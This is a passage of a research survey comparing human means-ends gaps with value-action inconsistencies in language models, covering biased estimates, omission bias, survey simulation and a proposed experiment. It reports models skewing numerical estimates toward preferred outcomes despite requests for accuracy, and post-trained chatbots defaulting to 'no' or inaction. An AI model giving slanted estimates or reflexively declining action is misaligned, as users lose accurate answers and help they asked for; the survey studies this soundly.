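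These biases may partly reflect a tendency to favour outcomes the user seems to want, even though the user had asked for accuracy. The bias was at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend had to run 200 metres naked. When the estimate decided only which of the two picked the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, but by less than they had favoured the good cause.

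Betley and colleagues also tested persistence. They told three models to send a small sum in bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts. The models made more attempts for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment was exploratory and covered fewer than 20 recipients, so the weakest correlation could be due to chance.

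### Why the results differ

Differences between the models can't be the whole explanation. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most capable models because of their cost, while Betley and colleagues focused on them. However, both studies included Kimi K2.5, which biased its estimates but wrote no better for outcomes it preferred.

A better explanation is that preferences influence what a model chooses to say or do more than how well it performs. Recommending, refusing, estimating and deciding to retry a payment all involve choosing between possible responses, while writing a better essay or reading a passage more carefully does not. Developers train assistants to do good work for every user, and Slama and colleagues suggest that this training may outweigh the influence of preferences on performance.

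How directly the model's action leads to the outcome may also matter. Lowering an estimate from 41 million to 36 million raised the good cause's chance of getting the money from zero to 100%. An essay might raise the chance of winning by only a small and unknown amount, so the formula for the value of a means would assign less value to the effort. Directness can't explain the results on the reading questions, where a correct answer was enough to earn the donation. The models could have denied money to recipients they disliked by answering wrongly, but they seem to have hardly ever done so.

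The studies also compared different kinds of outcomes. Betley and colleagues compared a good cause with a bad one, whereas many of Zhou and Ackerman's pairs contained a good outcome and a less good one, such as saving 60 people and saving one jellyfish. Models may respond to whether an outcome is good or bad but not to how good it is. However, the bias in the estimates often remained when Betley and colleagues removed the bad cause, which is evidence against this explanation.

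A single experiment could test these explanations by giving the same models the same outcomes and varying only the action needed to bring them about. In one version, a model would have to write an essay that wins a contest, and in another, it would have to give an estimate that passes a threshold. If the models' preferences affected only the estimates, the difference would be due to the type of action.

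### Concern for everyone and rejection of harm

The closest match to a human finding concerns moral objections. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to 15 models. They used six versions of the instructions, some with the order of the answers reversed, and repeated each question ten times. They compared the models' average ratings with those of the 282 people in Kahane and colleagues' second sample:

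| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and strongly reject instrumental harm. Ten of the 15 models scored significantly higher than lay people on beneficence and nine scored significantly lower on harm, but only five did both. Several of the larger models scored no higher than lay people on beneficence, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored lower. The large models rejected instrumental harm more consistently than they endorsed impartial beneficence.

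Four models gave such inconsistent answers about harm that the researchers reported no average for them. A tendency to agree with everything could also explain some of the high beneficence scores, but not when a model also scores low on harm, since agreeing with everything would raise both scores. The researchers also had GPT-4 write new statements, kept 90 after three experts reviewed them, and got similar results from the nine models they tested.

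So some models, like many people, combine concern for everyone with a refusal to harm anyone for the greater good. The scale doesn't measure whether a model would keep refusing as the benefit grew, which the kidney survey did measure in people. The models are also several generations old, dating from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Even within the same year, larger models differed a good deal from smaller ones.

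### Stated values and chosen actions

A *value-action gap* is a mismatch between the values a person or model states and what they then choose or do. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models how far they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings that each combined a country with a topic. For each value, the models then chose between an action that expressed it and one that went against it.

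The researchers' main measure, F1, makes the mismatch look larger than it was. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the stated value and the action conflicted in only 15 and 19 percent of cases. F1 ignores cases where a model agreed with a value and chose the action that expressed it, and those were the majority. For example, if a model accepts both the value and the action in 80 of 100 cases, rejects both in 5 and contradicts itself in 15, its answers match 85 percent of the time, but its F1 score is only 0.40.

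Some of the conflicts don't resemble a means-ends gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always erred by disagreeing with a value and then choosing the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly erred the other way, endorsing a value but choosing the action against it in 12 percent of all cases. In one such conflict, a model endorsed loyalty in American religious life, then chose to criticise members of its group publicly when it disagreed with them. As with Prothro and Grigg's statements about democracy, this is a contradiction only if the general statement allowed no exceptions.

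Most uses of a chatbot also don't involve choosing between two prepared actions. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had four models say which of ten values they would encourage in someone facing a dilemma, and then write that person a reply. The values in the replies matched the stated ones better than chance, but far from perfectly. When the models reasoned through four steps before replying, the match got worse for three models and improved only for Gemini 3 Flash.

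The changes were small (0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the scoring may have exaggerated the gap. The researchers counted a mismatch if a model said it would encourage a value but didn't mention that value in its reply, even though a good reply to someone choosing between two jobs may mention only the two or three values that matter most.

How well a model's values and actions match also depends on which answers the researcher allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In some versions the models had to pick a side, and in others they could also answer "depends" or say they had no preference.

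When models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the match between the two varied widely. Allowing extra answers, such as a neutral one, only in the abstract questions improved the match, and for one large Llama model the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing the extra answers in both parts brought many correlations down to zero or below. Many models then gave a neutral answer to most of the dilemmas, which left too few choices to produce a reliable ranking.

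Neither the high nor the low figure is the true size of the gap. Allowing neutral answers removes the comparisons where a model has little or no preference, so the remaining answers naturally match its choices better. But the result shows that asking about values and actions in the same format isn't enough to make a comparison fair. If a model has no preference and must pick a side both times, its two answers may conflict without revealing anything about its values, as can happen with a survey respondent who has never thought about housing supply.

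### Prices that contradict each other

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran the closest equivalent to a preference-reversal experiment. They gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's tastes and asked what that person would pay for certain flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also showed the models two priced offers and asked how much one price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between the offers.

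The two kinds of answer should agree. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $450 for flight A, which costs $360, and up to $600 for flight B, which costs $520. Flight A leaves the traveller $90 better off and flight B $80, so B would have to become $10 cheaper to be as attractive as A. If the model answers that B could cost $30 more and still be as attractive, its two answers rank the flights in opposite orders.

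There were 48 such comparisons for each model. The two methods disagreed by more than chance in 42 to 88 percent of them, depending on the model, but clear reversals occurred in only one to six of the 48. The disagreements were largest for hotels, where even the best-fitting set of values missed a model's answers by 19 to 45 percent of the typical price, compared with 2 to 6 percent for flights and apartments.

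Reversals were far more common among Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, but the rates aren't comparable. The students' bets were almost equal in average value, which makes reversals easy to produce. Ford and colleagues tested no people. Their models were also estimating someone else's preferences, so the inconsistency may come from how the models convert a description into dollars. Ford and colleagues also counted disagreements in both directions, so we can't tell from their figures whether the models' errors were mostly in one direction, as the students' were.

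### Human gaps that still need a direct test

Each of the human gaps has some counterpart in this research, but most of the counterparts lack the feature that made the human finding interesting:

| Gap in people | Closest test in models | What the test lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a principle but rejecting its policies | Shen and colleagues on values and actions | Policies meant to achieve the value |
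| Wanting a benefit but refusing the cost | Zhou and Ackerman on effort | A policy with a price |
| Doubting a problem because of its remedy | Betley and colleagues on biased estimates | A problem and a disliked remedy |
| Rejecting a harmful means to a good end | Marraffini and colleagues on moral statements | Benefits that rise in steps |
| Ranking options differently when the question changes | Ford and colleagues on prices | The model's own preferences |

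The giraffe estimates resemble solution aversion in one respect, since the consequences of an answer affected which answer the model gave. But the donation in the bet depended on the model's reply, whatever the true number of spots. In Campbell and Kay's climate experiment, a participant's temperature estimate had no effect on whether anyone adopted the policy. Researchers could test a model for solution aversion by running that experiment on it, but none of these studies did.

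They also didn't test the principle-implementation gap, although two of them contain hints of it. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's choices implied it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and they note that it may deny this preference when asked outright. That would be a conflict between a principle and a particular case, like those Prothro and Grigg found.

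The other hint, by contrast, is that two models may have a smaller gap than people do, or none. When Zhou and Ackerman had models rank 136 policies, MiMo V2.5 Pro put a cap-and-trade programme for carbon in its top three, and DeepSeek V3.2 did the same with a federal task force on systemic racism. Many people who want lower emissions or racial equality oppose policies of this kind. But the rankings don't show whether the models' gap is smaller, because the researchers didn't ask how much the models valued lower emissions or equality. A proper test would have a model judge the end and the policy in the same format, and say whether it expects the policy to work.

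## Whether the gaps in language models come from human text

Like many people, several language models endorse concern for everyone's welfare but reject harming anyone to promote it. They may have learned this from human writing, but their answers could have other causes. Knowing the cause would help predict what a model will say about a policy that nobody has written about.

Models may copy their gaps from human attitudes. To predict human writing, a model must learn that people who want lower emissions often complain about fuel taxes, and it may then express both attitudes as its own. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues more generally that models absorb human values along with human knowledge, though he relies on theory and reports no experiment. If he is right, a model should have gaps before post-training, on the same policies as people, and few gaps on policies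 that nobody has discussed. Its gaps may be smaller than the public's, because the people who write most about carbon taxes include economists who like them.

Models may instead reproduce findings about human biases from the textbooks, papers and news stories in their training text. Their gaps would then match the published results even where those results are wrong. Campbell and Kay's experiment on solution aversion found a 33-point difference that later research makes implausible, so a model that showed a difference that large would probably be reproducing the paper's result.

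Developers may also have taught models rules against certain means during post-training. If those rules caused the gap, the base model would not show it. The gap would appear mainly for means such as violence or deception, and it would be as large for an invented policy as for a familiar one.

Alternatively, the likeness to people may be superficial. A model's rating of an outcome may not influence its judgment of a policy, and two unconnected answers will often conflict. If so, the conflicts should come and go with the wording of the question, and they should involve different policies from those where people show gaps.

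More than one of these explanations could be true, and a model's refusal to harm anyone may have a different cause from its view of a carbon tax.

### Swapping the post-training data

Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by giving two base models each other's post-training data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this with OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published their training data and methods. Each post-training set pairs instructions with good responses. OLMo's usual set, Tulu-2, contains conversations with an assistant, while T5's, Flan, covers more than a thousand language tasks. The researchers trained each base model on each set three times, with different random seeds, which produced 12 models.

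They scored every model on 32 cognitive biases by comparing its answers to a neutral question and to a version of that question with a biasing detail. In one test, a manager decides how much testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol, and the biased version begins with a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 percent. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the detail moved the model's answer in the same direction it moves people's.

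The framing effect, in which people judge the same facts differently depending on how someone describes them, followed the base model closely:

| Average framing effect | Trained on Tulu-2 | Trained on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| T5-11B | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Few of the other biases were this tidy. To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured which models lay close together. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which for each model is

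s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other models in its group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The average over all models is near 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 if they overlap. The researchers calculated it from the 32 bias scores and again from 6,000 scores for individual scenarios. They repeated the scenario analysis on six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other groups had trained:

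| Models grouped by | 32 biases | 6,000 scenarios | Llama 2 and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping by base model worked better every time. An algorithm given no information about the models' training also split them into two groups almost entirely by base model.

But across the 32 biases, models with the same base were only about 11 percent closer to one another than to other models, and models with the same instruction data were only about 4 percent closer. Chance accounted for some of the remaining variation. For example, OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias, the preference for existing arrangements, in three runs that differed only in their random seed.

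Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. Their experiment shows that the base model matters more than the instruction data. It provides less evidence that human text is the source, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in training text. The comparison also detects only biases on which the base models differ, so it would not reveal any that both models had learned equally well from human writing.

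None of the 32 biases is a means-ends gap. The list includes loss aversion, stereotyping and a preference for smaller, earlier rewards. Status-quo bias could make someone oppose a new policy, and the framing effect resembles the rankings that change with the form of a question. But none of the tests measures both whether a model wants an outcome and whether it supports a means to it. Omission bias is not on the list either.

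Both main models are also small and old; T5 dates from 2020. The researchers swapped only the instruction data, so they did not test preference tuning or training on written principles, which are how a developer would most likely teach a model a rule against a means.

Itzhak and colleagues report three bias measures for two base models, and both models scored close to zero on all three. After instruction training, some of those scores rose to about 0.5. The researchers suggest that pretraining had left hidden tendencies that later training brought out. If so, a gap that appears only after post-training could still come from pretraining.

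### Reading about a bias

Models copy biases they have just read about. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this in *Mimicry Without Understanding* using loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Researchers express it as a ratio, λ. Someone with a λ of 2 dislikes losing $3 as much as she likes winning $6, so she will accept a coin toss that could win her $6 only if she stands to lose less than $3.

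Yechiam and Tarabeih gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 the abstract of one of three research reviews, which had estimated people's λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The models then accepted or rejected a series of coin tosses with a prize of $6 and increasing losses. ChatGPT's λ was 1.79 after the abstract with the highest estimate and 1.04 after the one with the lowest. It accepted about twice as many bets after the lowest estimate as after the highest. Qwen's λ moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.17 to 1.05. When ChatGPT read the full papers, its λ ranged from 1.52 to 1.08.

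The prompt told the models to answer using "only" the information provided. This could reasonably be taken as a request to choose as the people in the paper did, so some of the effect may come from following the instruction. However, models also copied people's choices in experiments without that instruction. In one, the prompt described a fictitious study whose participants were either loss averse or unusually keen to gamble, and the models' choices moved towards those of the participants. The shift was almost the same whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583.

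Another experiment involved two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, so these choices don't show that people like Tenits better. Both models still favoured Tenits in their own choices, and ChatGPT gave the same reason every time, that people preferred them.

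A model's response to an abstract in its prompt is only indirect evidence of how training on that abstract affects it. The model processes the prompt immediately before it answers, and nothing else in the prompt contradicts the abstract. In pretraining, the same abstract appears among trillions of words, including papers that dispute the finding. Pretraining also adjusts the model to predict the abstract's wording, which doesn't require it to gamble like the people described, so a model can learn that people are loss averse without becoming loss averse itself.

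Yechiam and Tarabeih's control sessions, in which the models read no abstract, are more informative about training. Loss aversion is one of the best-known findings in behavioural economics, so both models' training data almost certainly included many descriptions of it. Yet ChatGPT weighted losses only about 9 percent more than gains, and Qwen leaned slightly towards gambling. The models evidently had little loss aversion, at least by the end of post-training, which is evidence against the idea that models generally copy the biases described in their training data.

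Text can have a stronger effect when developers train a model on it directly. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), further training on such reactions shifted the extent to which Llama, Qwen and Gemma models expected negative treatment, all in the same direction. Other effects were less general. For example, Llama became much more likely to change its answers after pushback, but this tendency hardly changed in Qwen and Gemma.

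Concentrated extra training on a set of sentences probably affects a model more than the same sentences scattered through its pretraining data. A direct experiment would pretrain the same model on two versions of the text, one of them without the attitude or finding in question. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different collections of text but judged it too expensive.

### Post-training and the preference for doing nothing

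Omission bias comes closer to a means-ends gap than anything on Itzhak and colleagues' list. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that this bias is stronger in chatbots than in people. They gave moral dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans, and varied whether each option required someone to act.

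404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports how people and language models responded to dilemmas about helping others, such as one about a person who hates a job that helps many others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

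The models had a second bias that people largely lack, a tendency to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. On dilemmas adapted from an internet forum, switching between a question and its opposite changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Models could have copied a preference for inaction from people and exaggerated it, but they are unlikely to have picked up the "no" bias this way, because people hardly have it.

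Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, a chatbot, and Centaur, which researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chatbot had both biases and the other two versions had neither. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from training the model to be a chatbot.

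Chatbot training itself probably matters to the omission bias. Itzhak and colleagues' results suggest that a base model can have hidden biases which any further training might bring out, but Centaur was further trained on people's own choices and did not show the omission bias. All three versions belong to one model family, though, and other developers' methods may have different effects.

These results are weaker evidence that post-training teaches rules against particular means. Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule. A rule against harming people should have made them refuse harmful acts and accept harmless ones. Their behaviour better fits a general habit of caution, which they could have learned if the people rating their answers disliked drastic advice.

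In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measured omission bias with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to tell him to go ahead. In the second, he is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so it is choosing inaction regardless of the result.

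In three model families, the larger model did this less often:

| "No" to both questions | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion parameters) | 55% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 49% | 11% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9 and 27 billion) | 27% | 17% |

These percentages overstate how often models would choose inaction in ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated philosophers from different schools disagreed, and the average rate fell from 30 percent to 17 in random samples of all their scenarios. The measure also can't distinguish omission bias from a tendency to say "no", because "no" always means inaction. A model that ignored the scenarios and said "no" 74 percent of the time would answer "no" to both questions in 55 percent of pairs, the same rate as the smaller Gemma model.

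The bias shrinks as models get larger, which suggests that some of it is just confusion. Developers usually give the models in a family similar post-training, and a larger model should learn a rule at least as well as a smaller one, so a bias learned as a rule should not shrink with size. But a larger model should be better at noticing that the two questions reverse the outcome. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that models answered more consistently when prompted to consider moral principles first, though some then became too willing to act.

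Some developers publish rules against particular means. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists a few acts that the models must never perform, however persuasive the argument, such as helping to create biological weapons. These rules are moral constraints. They restrict what the model itself does and don't require it to prevent the same acts by others. A model that follows them will sometimes, by design, reject a means to a good end. But the rules give it no reason to oppose a carbon tax or a new apartment building, so trained rules can explain only some of the gaps that models might share with people.

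### Contradictions that depend on the wording

A simple way to test whether a model's answer expresses a stable preference is to change trivial details of the question. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements. They conclude that earlier findings about these judgements do not hold up. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports that the values models express also vary from one use to another. If relabelling the options can change a judgement, a conflict between a model's views of an end and the means to it may result only from the labels.

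In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), human experts and language models rated how well people functioned and decided whether to grant them disability benefits. Neither group's ratings were significantly related to its decisions. This similarity does not show that the models inherited the inconsistency from human text, because the same result would appear in any model whose ratings and decisions were unrelated, whatever its training text contained.

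A similarity between models and people is more informative when both make the same mistakes on the same questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found this in everyday reasoning. For instance, both could work out when soup would get warmer but did poorly at saying that soup left on a table gets colder. The pattern was consistent across 46 open models. In 15 of 22 comparisons, one Gemma model's answers matched individual people's about as well as people's answers matched one another. Two unconnected sets of answers would be very unlikely to agree question by question in this way. Human text is the obvious common source, although some questions may be harder for any system. Researchers could make the same comparison for means-ends gaps if they had human and model answers about the same policies.

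### Models that play survey respondents

Some researchers ask models to answer surveys as particular people, such as a 45-year-old Republican with a college degree. If models learn human attitudes along with their contradictions, these simulated people should contradict themselves about as often as real people do, but they generally don't.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared respondents simulated by three language models with real respondents in three American surveys. Opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among simulated respondents as among real ones. Political party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three models,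 was the least realistic on every measure.

Real people form many of their opinions one issue at a time, which can leave gaps between the outcomes they want and the policies they support. A Democrat may want lower emissions and still vote against a carbon tax because she drives to work. A model that relies mostly on her party will tend to give the Democratic answer to both questions. Bang and colleagues' results suggest that simulated people would have smaller gaps than real people on subjects that divide the parties, though the study did not compare ends with means.

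Making the answers more random weakens the correlations between issues, but it also makes simulated people less consistent when asked the same question again. With common remedies such as more random sampling or invented life stories, people simulated by Qwen switched sides between two askings in 15 to 18 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for real respondents after ten days. Someone who wants lower rents and opposes new building usually still holds both views a week later, so random contradictions poorly imitate a means-ends gap. Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each simulated person lasting departures from the party line, such as being more conservative than fellow Democrats on banking.

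Simulated people can also agree more than real people do about which means to use. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used GPT-6 Sol to simulate people answering Korean government surveys. One question was whether to support marriage and childbirth through tax benefits or cash payments. Among the public, 56% chose tax benefits and 44% chose cash, compared with 11% and 89% of the simulated people. Both options serve the same end, so the simulated answers evidently reflect a strong preference about means that did not come from the Korean public.

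Other studies also find that models are more consistent than people, though with exceptions. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer to differently worded versions of a question about 85 percent of the time, and eight of nine models did so every time. But when the researchers repeated personality questions word for word, Qwen gave the same answer only 54 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for people.

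Models can be too sensitive to wording even when they are too consistent across issues. Bang and colleagues simulated an earlier experiment in which people saw news stories that framed government spending in different ways. Real people's opinions on the story's subject had shifted by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for the people simulated by Qwen and 0.45 for those simulated by Gemma. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier research finding that models lack several human response biases and react to changes in wording that don't affect people.

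Models imitate people better when someone explains how people decide. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, tested 12 models on 30 findings about privacy and security. Some of the findings are inconsistencies, such as people disclosing more sensitive information when they control which of their answers become public. The models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models were not reliably better.

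Scores improved when the prompt told the models to reason with limited attention and weigh the loss of privacy against the benefits, and on some tests of behaviour scores exceeded 95. So a model can produce some human inconsistencies when asked to, even if it isn't otherwise prone to them.

Playing a character is different from answering as an assistant, so these studies can't show where an assistant's gaps come from. But they weaken the case that models copy human attitudes closely, because asking a model to imitate a person should bring out whatever human contradictions it has learned.

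### A test that would separate the explanations

None of the published experiments described here compares a model's views of ends and means before and after post-training. The design proposed below would make that comparison.

Each item would consist of two choices in the same format. The first is between two outcomes, such as 10 percent lower emissions and 10 percent fewer road deaths. The second is between two policies that deliver those outcomes, such as a carbon tax and better street lighting. The prompt would state that each policy is certain to work, that its outcome won't happen without it, and that each costs the average household €100 a year. The gap is then

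G = P(chooses the end) − P(chooses the policy that delivers it)

A model that picked lower emissions 80 percent of the time and the carbon tax 50 percent of the time would have a gap of 30 percentage points. If its choices depended only on results and costs, the gap would be about zero.

The prompt should say that each policy is certain to work, because uncertainty can create a false gap. If each policy raised the chance of its outcome from 0.2 to 0.5, the difference in value between the policies would be only 0.3 times the difference between the outcomes. A model whose choices were slightly random would pick its preferred side less often when choosing between policies than when choosing between outcomes, even if it had no objection to the policy. After measuring the gap under certainty, researchers could vary the stated effect and cost to see whether the model's choices changed. They should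 also ask the model to estimate each policy's chance of working, since its estimate may differ from what the prompt says.

Half the policies would be familiar. Some, such as carbon taxes, the Green New Deal and tax rebates for electric cars, could come from the 24 American survey questions used in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026). In that study, models estimated what people believe others think. Asking a model for this estimate as well as its own choice would help to distinguish knowing that a policy is unpopular from opposing it.

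The other half of the policies would be invented. In an imaginary country, glassworks might release a harmful gas called velin, and towns might draw lots each month to decide which furnaces can run. Some policies in each half would involve harming or deceiving someone. A sample of people would also answer every question, so researchers could compare the model's gaps with human ones for each policy.

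Base models often don't answer questions, so the researchers would present the items as a partly completed questionnaire and record the probability of each option's letter as the next token. They would give the post-trained model the same document, swap the order of the options and try several sets of labels. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Base model | Post-trained model | Invented policies | Where gaps fall |
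|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied attitudes | Gap | Similar gap | Small gap | Policies that people oppose |
| Copied findings | Gap | Similar gap | Small gap | Policies with a published gap |
| Trained rules | Little or no gap | Gap | As large as for familiar policies | Harmful or deceptive means |
| Superficial likeness | Unstable answers | Unstable answers | As large as for familiar policies | No consistent set |

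Some results would still be ambiguous. A gap that appeared only after post-training could be a tendency from pretraining that the later training brought out. To check, researchers could use Itzhak and colleagues' method of giving a second base model the same post-training. If the gap came from a rule taught in post-training, the second model should show the gap too. A model may also treat an invented policy like a familiar one. If it opposes a "velin tax" but accepts the same payment as a "velin fee", its opposition to taxes has probably carried over to the invented policy, as it does in some people.

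A language model might show the gap because it copied people's attitudes or because it copied research findings about them. These explanations predict similar results, because researchers have mostly studied policies that people really do oppose. Invented policies could separate the two explanations, since no existing text mentions those policies. Researchers could train one copy of a base model on letters and interviews in which residents of an imaginary country ask for cleaner air and complain about a furnace lottery. They could train a second copy on scientific reports that describe the same contradiction without quoting residents, and a third on letters from residents who want cleaner air and like the lottery.

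If only the first copy came to favour clean air and oppose the lottery, the model would have copied the residents' attitudes. If the second copy did too, describing the gap would be enough to produce it. The researchers should repeat the training with much less text, because a gap that appears only after thousands of letters about one policy would be weak evidence of what models learn from ordinary pretraining.
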